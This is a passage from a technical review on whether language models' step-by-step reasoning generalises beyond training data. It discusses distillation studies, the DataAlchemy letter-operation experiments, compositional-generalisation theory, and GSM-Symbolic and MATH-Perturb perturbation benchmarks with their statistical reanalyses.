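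Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, study the same question one sentence at a time. They have a distilled model answer new questions, then compute each sentence's probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. This probability is the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities, so long sentences don't score lower just for being long. A sentence counts as a teacher sentence if it is much more probable under the teacher than under the original student. It counts as boosted if its probability is roughly the same under those two models but clearly different, usually higher, under the distilled model, meaning that distillation amplified something the student already did.

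On competition maths and hard science questions, these two categories together made up over 70% of sentences on average. Teacher sentences appeared on questions the student had never seen in training, most often near the start, where the student analyses the question and plans its work. They were also more common in correct answers. Students therefore carry over more than the teacher's verbal habits to new problems.

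Boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers from the two smaller models, but in LIMO-v2, a model distilled from only 800 examples, they were more common in the later parts of correct answers. Distillation evidently strengthens harmful patterns in the student model as well as useful ones. These are correlations, and an answer that resembles a stronger model's is more likely to be right for many reasons. But when Liu and colleagues chose the training solutions that contained the most teacher sentences, the resulting models scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than models trained on randomly chosen solutions. The gain is small, but it supports the idea that the teacher's sentences contain something useful.

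### Whether imitated reasoning is reasoning

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that a model can reason by imitating a person thinking aloud, whether or not it understands what it writes. Some philosophers would not call this reasoning, however many problems the models solve. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. By imitating a person thinking aloud, a model can use what it has written, notice errors and arrive at an answer that it could not have given at once. They point out that people also learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and use rules of thumb whose basis they couldn't explain.

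Kempt and Lavie respond to an objection from Felin and Holweg, who argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that a statistical model cannot reason fully because it has no causal beliefs about the world. Without such beliefs, a model can give an answer that matches the structure of the question but makes no causal sense, which is close to stylistic replication. Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning is brittle, lacks common sense and can let one wrong step spoil everything after it. But they think the objection sets too high a standard, since most people don't reason from first principles most of the time either.

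Kempt and Lavie's argument depends heavily on their behavioural definition of reasoning. Anyone who thinks reasoning requires understanding will reject the conclusion, whatever the benchmarks show. Still, the behavioural definition is the one that experiments can test, and it doesn't count every imitation as reasoning. The model that learned from shuffled steps also imitated a person thinking aloud, but its extra text was not reasoning by their standard, because the model didn't use what it had written and solved no more problems than before.

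### When the ability comes with the form

Later steps in a chain of thought can build on earlier ones, so a model that learns to write down results in a sensible order can use them, even if it learned the habit by copying. A confident tone, a numbered list or an overview paragraph gives the model nothing to calculate with. This is probably why imitating ChatGPT's style did not make LLaMA more accurate on broad tests, while imitating R1's style helped Qwen2.5-32B so much.

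Copying the form of worked answers seems to help most when a model already has the separate skills but only sometimes combines them correctly. If it almost never succeeds, more steps give it more chances to go wrong, and it probably needs new knowledge or simpler examples first. Writing out steps may not help at all on tasks that depend on recall. Shrestha and colleagues gave models a short round of reinforcement learning on 100 history questions. The original 3B model gained 14.8 points by learning to answer briefly, while the version already trained on logic puzzles, which tended to reason at length, ended only 10.8 points above the original model's starting score.

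The studies found these conditions in student models with at most 70 billion parameters, nearly all released by 2025. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a method along with its form, but none of these studies tested that. All the students had learned a great deal in pretraining, unlike the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on letter puzzles, so copying the form could bring out abilities they already had.

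## Step-by-step reasoning beyond the training data: a controlled experiment

Outsiders can't say exactly which problems were new to the distilled models. Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty with DataAlchemy, a setup in which they generate all the training data, train models on it from scratch, and test them on problems that differ from it in a known way. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning becomes a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They published the work in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

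### Two operations on strings of letters

DataAlchemy uses the 26 letters of the alphabet and strings of two to six letters. It has two main operations. A rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, as in the rot-13 cipher. A shift moves the first letter to the end of the string. Each problem gives a string and a sequence of operations, usually two, and the model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final string.

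Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting NCCYR gives CCYRN. Shifting first gives PPLEA, and rotating that also gives CCYRN. The order never affects the result, because rotation changes each letter regardless of its position and shifting moves each letter regardless of what it is. A model that should shift first can therefore write the wrong intermediate step, NCCYR, and still reach the right answer. The researchers score the steps and the answer both separately and together. They also measure how close a wrong output is to the right one, but the DataAlchemy scores given here count only exact matches.

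A model trained from scratch is trained on the alphabet only in this experiment, so the letters are 26 arbitrary symbols to it, and it has to learn the rotation as 26 separate replacements. The operations appear as labels with no description, so a model can learn what a label means only from examples that contain it.

### New combinations of known operations

Zhao and colleagues report these scores for the steps and answer together:

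| Test problems | Exact match |
|---|---|
| A pair of operations from the training data | 100% |
| A new pair, made of operations from the training data | 0.01% |
| A pair with one operation missing from the training data | 0% |
| A pair with both operations missing from the training data | 0% |

The last two rows provide little evidence about reasoning. A model that has never met the label for a shift cannot learn from its data what the label means, and a person with the same examples could not work it out either. The same problem affects a test in which the researchers trained on strings from the first half of the alphabet and tested on the second half, because the training data lacked half of the replacements that make up the rotation.

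The second row is a fair test because the model trained on three of the four ordered pairs of the two operations and was tested on the fourth. Even the 0.01% score is probably luck. For a few strings, such as ANAN, a rotation and a shift give the same result, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

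The separate scores for steps and answers show two opposite mismatches:

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three pairs | Two shifts | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three pairs | Two rotations | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotation, then shift | Shift, then rotation | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, then rotation | Rotation, then shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models carry out the first operation correctly and then finish as if the problem were one of the trained pairs. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example from a model trained only on a rotation followed by a shift. Asked to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC, then put the label for a shift where the second rotation belonged, and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because two rotations of 13 places cancel out. The shift is a reasoning error because it doesn't follow from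 the question, and stylistic replication because it completes the only pattern in the training data.

In the last two rows, the models write the steps for the trained order and get the right answer only because the order doesn't affect the result. To confirm this, the researchers added a third operation, which reverses the string. Reversing APPL and then shifting it gives PPAL, but shifting and then reversing gives ALPP. Models trained on one order of these two operations scored 0% on the other, for both steps and answers.

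When a model is trained on a single pair, every example has the same two labels. The model can reach zero training loss without using them, so training does not push it to use them. This weakness of learning from examples depends on how little the examples vary.

### Problems of a different length

When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on four-letter strings, it scored 100% on that length and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, which should give TYYDV, the model output TYYV, dropping a letter to match the length it was trained on. Performance on other lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text into groups, which exposed the model to more than one length.

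Changing the number of steps has the same effect. The researchers asked a model trained only on pairs of rotations to rotate AABD once, which gives NNOQ. The model wrote eight letters ending in NNOQ, rotated those last four back, and answered AABD. It had produced the correct answer but kept going because every problem in its training had two steps. This is a clear case of stylistic replication, similar to when the distilled model kept expressing doubt about its translation of a one-line greeting.

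### Larger models and a quick repair

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on DataAlchemy problems with two operations:

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained pairs | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of trained operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Pair with an operation missing from training | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
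| Trained pairs, with 5% noise in the prompt | 32.30% | 9.96% |

The researchers created the noise by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens at random. Some loss is inevitable, since it isn't obvious how to rotate a meaningless symbol.

The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of the same narrow kind. Both models had learned a great deal from pretraining, but this much repetition can make one template dominate, much as training on short puzzle solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on mathematics. The results show that fine-tuning can make a capable model this rigid, but not that the model was already rigid, because before fine-tuning it had no way to know the DataAlchemy labels and answered the problems at random.

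The small models needed few examples to learn the missing combination. In a further round of fine-tuning, these examples had to make up only about 0.015% of the data, or 150 in a million. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. But so few examples cannot include most of the strings in the test, so the models must have applied the combination to strings they had not seen it with. This looks more like learning an operation than copying an answer, and it suggests that the models were missing very little information.

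### A bound that allows any result

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B · TV(P, Q) + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the model's expected loss on test problems, R̂_train is its average loss on its n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If B is 1, the training loss is 0.02, the distance is 0.3, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, then the test loss is at most 0.02 + 0.60 + 0.012, or about 0.63.

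The loss can never exceed B, so an upper limit of B or more excludes nothing. The middle term alone reaches B when the distance is one half. In the tests on new combinations, the distance is 1, its maximum, because every test problem contains the held-out pair and no training problem does. The theorem is therefore consistent with any score from 0% to 100% in the experiments it is meant to explain. It also doesn't show that the loss has to rise with the distance, only that the upper limit does.

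The bound is loose partly because its proof allows the loss to be anywhere between −B and B. The loss is in fact between 0 and B, so its averages under two distributions differ by at most B times the distance between them, and the factor of 2 can be removed. The improved bound still gives no information when the distance is 1.

The last term has a more serious problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. The inequality holds for a model fixed before the data are drawn, but training selects a model because it does well on those examples. For example, a lookup table that stores 10,000 training examples and answers everything else wrongly has a training loss of 0. With no distribution shift, the bound would put its test loss below about 0.012, when the true loss could be close to 1. The standard fixes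 are to measure the loss on fresh examples or to prove a bound that holds for every model the training could have produced.

According to a second theorem in the paper, the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem contains more unfamiliar elements. The proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. That assumption already implies the exponential fall, so the theorem adds no evidence for it.

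### Is the experiment too narrow?

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that DataAlchemy doesn't involve reasoning, because rotating letters follows a fixed procedure, while reasoning means choosing between several approaches and sometimes abandoning one. A DataAlchemy model has no way to write "wait" and start again. This is a good objection to the paper's broad title, but it does less to explain the results. Following two familiar instructions in a new order should be easier than choosing an approach, and the models could not do it.

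Goedecke also argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reveal anything about large ones. But Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters that they trained from scratch, so size alone probably isn't the cause. Finally, he objects that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their field. The comparison matters because calling the models' reasoning a "mirage" implies that somebody does meet the standard they fail.

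The strongest criticism is that the training data had too little variety. With two operations and three training pairs, a model can fit every example without learning that operations are interchangeable parts. Commercial models train on a much wider variety of tasks, which might force them to learn this. An older experiment tested the effect of variety directly.

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, also trained small models from scratch on strings of arbitrary symbols. Each problem had five steps, and each step either applied one of four operations or left the string unchanged, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. After training on only 30 to 100 of the combinations, a model that wrote out its intermediate strings solved the rest almost perfectly. A model that gave only the final answer failed on new combinations even after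 training on 2,000 of them.

Their explanation for the difference is that a model computes each written step in a separate pass through the network. To answer without writing out steps, it must do all five operations in a single pass, and it can't use an operation stored only in an early layer for a later step. It would need copies of the operation in several layers, and much more varied data to learn them.

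In one experiment, Ramesh and colleagues' model succeeded even without written steps. The experiment paired 25 operations that change symbols with 25 that move them, the same division as DataAlchemy's rotation and shift. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the model solved the others. The kind of operation therefore can't explain why the DataAlchemy models failed.

Variety in the training data didn't help with everything. Models trained only on single operations did not learn to combine them. Models that had seen each operation in one fixed position did not learn to use it in other positions unless the training data included some examples of that. The LSTM, an older kind of network, failed in the same setup where transformers succeeded. This is evidence against Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that the data, rather than the architecture, determines whether step-by-step reasoning works.

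### A pretrained model with five operations

In November 2026, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reported an experiment close to a repeat of DataAlchemy with more varied data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings of six symbols with five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. The three versions of the training data in the table below each contained about 5,000 steps in total, a tiny amount next to the 3 million examples for Qwen3-14B. They tested chains of up to nine operations:

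| Training examples | Written steps, 3 operations | Written steps, 9 operations | Answer only, 3 operations | Answer only, 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 91.8% | 22.3% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| Chains of three | 99.3% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% |
| Chains of three and five | 100% | 90.4% | 51.0% | 5.7% |

A model trained on chains of three solved most chains of nine, a result that is unexpected under Zhao and colleagues' account. Models trained on data in which one operation appeared only by itself, never in a chain, still scored between 67% and 87% on chains of nine, depending on the operation.

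The content of the steps also matters. In the standard format, each step repeats the current string and lists the operations still to come. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, the average score on chains of seven fell from 85% to 68%.

The comparison with DataAlchemy is imperfect because operations such as "reverse" have ordinary names that surely appeared in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, while DataAlchemy's labels have no meaning outside it. But in real use, models mostly work with operations that appeared in their pretraining data, so this experiment is probably the better guide to how they behave there.

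### Combining skills in harder tasks

Evidence from mathematics and programming is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reported much better results in programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from almost no success to 60–70% on unseen combinations of skills, such as a simulation with both a moving box and gravity. The paper suggests that programs can combine two skills by joining modules, while mathematics may require a new strategy. The model's score stayed near zero on tasks that needed a kind of motion unlike any in training.

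Several studies suggest that models need at least some practice at combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped a great deal if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without them, the same training brought no improvement, although the model could already solve each part. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) withheld one operation from reinforcement learning on string problems. Adding examples of that operation alone did not make up for the omission, but adding combinations that used it did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, in which practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but practice on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

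Liang and colleagues' models learned to chain an operation they had only seen alone, which seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' result. The difference may be that Liang and colleagues' training data contained chains of the other four operations, written in a format that made every step look alike. The DataAlchemy models had also practised combining operations, but they still failed on the fourth pair because they had practised too few combinations.

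### How many combinations are enough

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove a result about the number required. Suppose a task consists of T steps and each step has D possible operations, so that there are D^T tasks. They show that a learner can handle all of them with at least 98% probability after training on

D · ln(100 · D · T)

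tasks chosen at random, if it gets unlimited examples of each training task and a few demonstrations of the new one. The formula reflects how long it takes to see everything once. A random task omits a given operation at a given step with probability 1 − 1/D, so after this many tasks the chance that any operation is still missing at any step is at most 1%.

With five steps and five choices, as in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives 40 tasks out of 3,125. Their models needed 30 to 100, which is close, even though the models were given task labels instead of having to infer the task from demonstrations. For DataAlchemy, with two steps and two choices, the formula gives 12 random draws from only four pairs. Those draws would usually include all four, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a pair deliberately left out of training.

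The theorem only guarantees that some learner succeeds. The learner in the proof picks the most likely operations from a fixed list of candidates, and a neural network may not behave the same way. Abedsoltan and colleagues also show that if an adversary chooses the training tasks, a learner trained on nearly all tasks, with written steps, can still fail on the rest.

### What the theory says about written steps under shift

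A new combination is wholly unfamiliar as measured by total variation distance, even if every part of it is familiar. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, look at the smaller questions that a chain of thought creates. Their example is a model trained only on products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition. It has never seen 7 × 26, but it can work out the answer using the kinds of questions it was trained on: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

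They split the expected loss into two parts:

R ≤ E[ℓ(f(q̂), f(q))] + E[ℓ(f(q), g(q))]

Here f gives the model's answers, g gives the correct ones, and ℓ is the loss. The last small question is q if all the earlier steps are right, and q̂ is the one the model reaches by following its own steps. The first part is the drawback of written steps, since an earlier mistake may lead the model to the wrong last question. The second part is small whenever questions like 140 + 42 are well covered in training, however strange the original question was, and this is the benefit of written steps.

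Zhang and colleagues prove that this effect can be as large as the loss function allows, even for a model that is almost exactly right on every question, unless small differences in one step lead only to limited differences in the next. Under that condition, the effect of mistakes may stay bounded or grow with the number of steps. They also assume that someone supplies the right way to break up the question. The DataAlchemy models failed to find it themselves, since they could carry out a rotation but called for a shift instead.

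Liang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to models that have to produce each step token by token. If each of T steps has k tokens and R_i is the expected loss on step i, then

R_final ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (R_1 + … + R_T)

If a model ranks a wrong token as the most likely, it gives the right token a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least log 2, or (log 2)/k when averaged over the step's k tokens. A step with an expected loss of R_i can therefore go wrong with a probability of at most R_i · k / log 2. The final answer can be wrong only if some step goes wrong, and the loss is then at most B. For a four-letter string with one token per letter and an expected loss of 0.01 on each of two steps, the chance of any mistake is below 12%.

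This limit avoids both faults in Zhao and colleagues' bound. It depends on the loss on single steps, which can be small even when the whole combination is new. A companion result covers every model in the class, and so accounts for the one selected during training. If the steps differ between training and test, the limit grows, for each step, by the largest gap between training loss and test loss that any model in the class could have.

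The extra text probably explains how DataAlchemy's results fit this theory. When a model has to rotate UHFC as the second of two rotations, the operation is familiar, but the text before it contains a pair of labels that never occurred in training. The step is familiar only to a model that has learned to ignore the rest of the text, and the model evidently did not learn that from three training pairs.

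But Liang and colleagues' limit also guarantees nothing for real models. Its sampling term grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples. For a model with 4 billion parameters and 5,000 examples, that root is about 900, far above any realistic B. The theory gives a plausible reason why Qwen3-4B did well on long chains, but it could not have predicted the scores.

Written steps can also make a problem harder to learn. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, study a problem in which each input is a long row of 1s and −1s and the answer is the product of k of them, in positions the model has to discover. The written steps multiply the relevant numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. The researchers skew the training data so that the relevant numbers are often all equal. A one-layer transformer that answers directly learns this version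 easily, because it can find the relevant positions by how often their numbers match. With written steps, any skew makes learning worse, and a complete skew makes it impossible.

In the extreme case where the relevant numbers are always equal, the product of any two is always 1. Every written step in the training data is then 1, and the model can't learn from these steps which numbers to multiply. The labels in DataAlchemy's single-pair training have the same defect, because they never change. The training also works only if a very small share of the steps are wrong, and that share roughly halves when k doubles. These proofs cover a one-layer transformer and one training procedure, so they show that written steps can be worse than none, but not how often this happens in large models.

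## Reasoning errors when numbers, names or clauses change

Writing out the steps should help a model solve an unfamiliar problem if each step is familiar. School arithmetic is convenient for testing this because researchers can change the numbers in a word problem and keep the operations the same. Most of them start from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Many models were probably trained on these problems, so they may answer the originals correctly from memory.

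### From one problem to many

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 24 = 72. To make a template, a researcher replaces the name and the numbers with variables and writes the answer as a formula. If she sells x clips in April and x/d in May, the total is x + x/d, and x must be a multiple of d so that May's sales are a whole number. A program can then fill in new values and calculate the correct answer.

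Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, set x to 30 and d to 5. Natalia now sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May, so the answer is 36. Another variant, constructed for this report, keeps these numbers and adds that four of the April clips were slightly smaller than the rest. The answer is still 36.

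Changing a name does not change the calculation, so a model that makes errors when only the name changes probably depends on the exact text. Changing the numbers keeps the operations the same but requires new arithmetic. An added clause may require another step, such as applying a discount, or it may be irrelevant, in which case the model must ignore it.

Wrong answers to the variant with the smaller clips would suggest different causes:

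| Answer | Likely working | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30 + 5, with a fifth of 30 worked out wrongly | Faulty arithmetic |
| 32 | 30 + 6 − 4 | Irrelevant clause taken as relevant |
| 45 | 30 + 15 | Original solution reused, with its "half as many" |

The answer 35 is a reasoning error, and the answer 45 is stylistic replication. The answer 32 is harder to classify. Subtracting the small clips doesn't follow from the question, but a model may do it because school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't use. All three answers count as wrong in an accuracy score.

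### The 2024 results

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before every question. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
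|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, and most of the loss in the second column of scores came from new numbers. The relevant clauses made the problems longer, so lower scores on those are unsurprising. In the original version of one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills above $10, so the same call costs $18.

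Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" comes from this test and is in percentage points, since Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from about 84% on the full GSM8K test set to 18% with the added clauses. Including eight solved variants of the same problem in the prompt, all without the extra clause, did not prevent the drop in the stronger models.

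Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. Their table already gave some reason to doubt that the number changes supported this, since GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point when the numbers changed.

### Did the drops exceed chance?

The 50 variants of each problem also form 50 exams, each with one variant of all 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that a model's score varied between these exams, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. A blog post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), replied that a model's score is bound to vary if it sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

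If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 · p · (1 − p)). At p = 0.8 this is 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points. The reported gaps are smaller.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that a model that understood a question would answer every renamed variant correctly, so its answers should not be treated as coin flips. This is a reasonable description of an ideal reasoner but a very strict standard for anyone else. They accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

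The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new names and numbers and one did significantly better. Two of these four results look doubtful and may come from rows copied by mistake. In the published table, the base versions of Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have the same scores and margins of error on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, although the base and instruction-tuned scores on the original problems differ by 17 points for Gemma-7b and 13 for Llama3-8b.

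Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and fitted a model of this form to the answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · V + u

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, so b measures the effect of the change. u is the difficulty of the template, which the original and its 50 variants share. Without it, 50 failures on variants of one hard problem would count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models, but not for the base version of Gemma-7b. If the change had no real effect on any model, 20 tests at the 5% level would still produce one false positive on average.

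A model's accuracy may have dropped even if a test finds no significant drop. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so for a model at 88% it has a standard error of about 3 points, and a test could easily miss a real loss of 5 points. Taken together, the models show weak evidence of a decline in the ICLR Blogposts analysis.

### Larger numbers

A decline could also come from harder arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template can't generate the problem it came from, because the original has 62 toys in total and the template draws totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often they would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as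 large as the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B the gap was under one point. These estimates also cover only one of the 100 templates, so they may not hold for the others.

Długosz and colleagues found that, across the whole dataset, the numbers in the variants were larger than in the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. They also gave each question a numeric load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The toy problem mentions 31, 8, 9 and 62, for a load of about 5.1. A variant with 60, 50, 40 and 300 has a load of about 7.6.

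Adding this load to the statistical model made the effect non-significant in four of the eight cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the size of the numbers harmless because Gemma2-9B adds numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. That judgment seems to hold for Gemma2-9B but not for weaker models.

Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the prompt to look for other causes of the drops. Phi-2's drop survived two rewordings in plain English but disappeared when the model wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the examples first listed the given quantities and the target, so the model had probably been losing track of which number belonged to what. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

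These diagnoses are tentative. For five of the eight models, the drop disappeared under every alternative prompt, so these models may just have been sensitive to the original prompt's format. All 20 models were also small and older, with under 30 billion parameters.

### Clauses that might matter

Chance and large numbers can't explain why accuracy drops when a problem includes an irrelevant clause, such as a mention of five small kiwis. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that this drop was significant for every model. It is still unclear whether the models were wrong to use the clause, since a person might also wonder why the problem mentioned it.

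In March 2026, the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of these questions. On those 117, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

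This is good evidence that ambiguity explains part of the drop, but the filter may have been too strict. It rejected clauses that most careful readers would ignore, such as a note that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before and a note that bags "used to contain" 8 kilograms last season. Human judges would have been better than the language model that did the filtering, because clauses that one model easily recognises as irrelevant are likely to be the ones other models ignore. The filtering itself therefore probably made the drop on the remaining 117 smaller.

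Some of the original failures are also hard to excuse. One problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but the reasoning model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid a year earlier.

### Edits that make the old method fail

Changing numbers in a template tests whether a model can repeat a method. It can't show whether the model would notice that the method no longer applies. For that, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 problems from MATH's hardest level and had 12 doctoral students edit each one twice. One edit changed the answer but left the method intact. The other was about as small but made the original method fail. These are the accuracies, in percent, for five of their 18 models:

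| Model | Original | Method still works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The two reasoning models lost almost no accuracy when the original method still worked on the edited problems. MetaMath-13B's results are an example of memorization. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set and 5% of those from the test set, but after edits that left the method intact, it solved 7% and 8%, respectively.

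The fall in the last column is harder to interpret because these edits usually make a problem harder, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial, whereas the altered riddles are easier than the famous ones. Even a model with no memory of the original problems would lose marks. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and traced eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to a remembered method or problem. With so few answers, these shares are rough.

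One of these errors occurs on a problem about ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen to give a presentation. The original question is how likely the three are to sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these are consecutive, so the probability is 1/12. In the edited version, the presenters are chosen in order, and the question is how likely the first is to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle. There are 10 choices for that seat and 2 ways to arrange the neighbours, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify, and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated the new conditions correctly, but then reduced them to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

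The reduction is a reasoning error because it drops a condition, and it leads to the stock answer. When Huang and colleagues asked the same question 20 times, Claude answered correctly in half of the trials, and only 30% of its mistakes followed this pattern. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually handles a problem.

### Newer models on changed numbers

By 2026, the drop in accuracy caused by new names and numbers had nearly disappeared in at least one capable model. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (May 2026), Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and the original problems. The model answered in prose, by writing a single program, or by writing and running code step by step.

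| Method | Original | Changed | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Running code did not help, and the differences between methods were not significant. This makes sense if arithmetic was no longer the problem, because running code does not correct a misreading of the question. The loss of 1.3 points with written steps is probably real. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about 1% of the time, although this estimate assumes the 1,000 problems are independent, and they come from just 100 templates. GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training data ended, so some of the model's success may come from having seen the variants too.

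A few of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. One problem has a flower bed 111 feet long, plants that grow 12 inches wide, a gap of 1.5 feet "between every plant", and an owner who already has 17 flowers and can buy more for $6 each. Haiku consistently answered about $162. The official answer is $342, which comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 and ignores the width of the plants. If the problem is read literally, 45 plants fill the bed exactly, with 45 feet of plants and 66 feet of gaps, so the owner buys 28 more for $168. Kutakh counts this as a failure of understanding, but Haiku's answer is much closer to $168 than the official one is.

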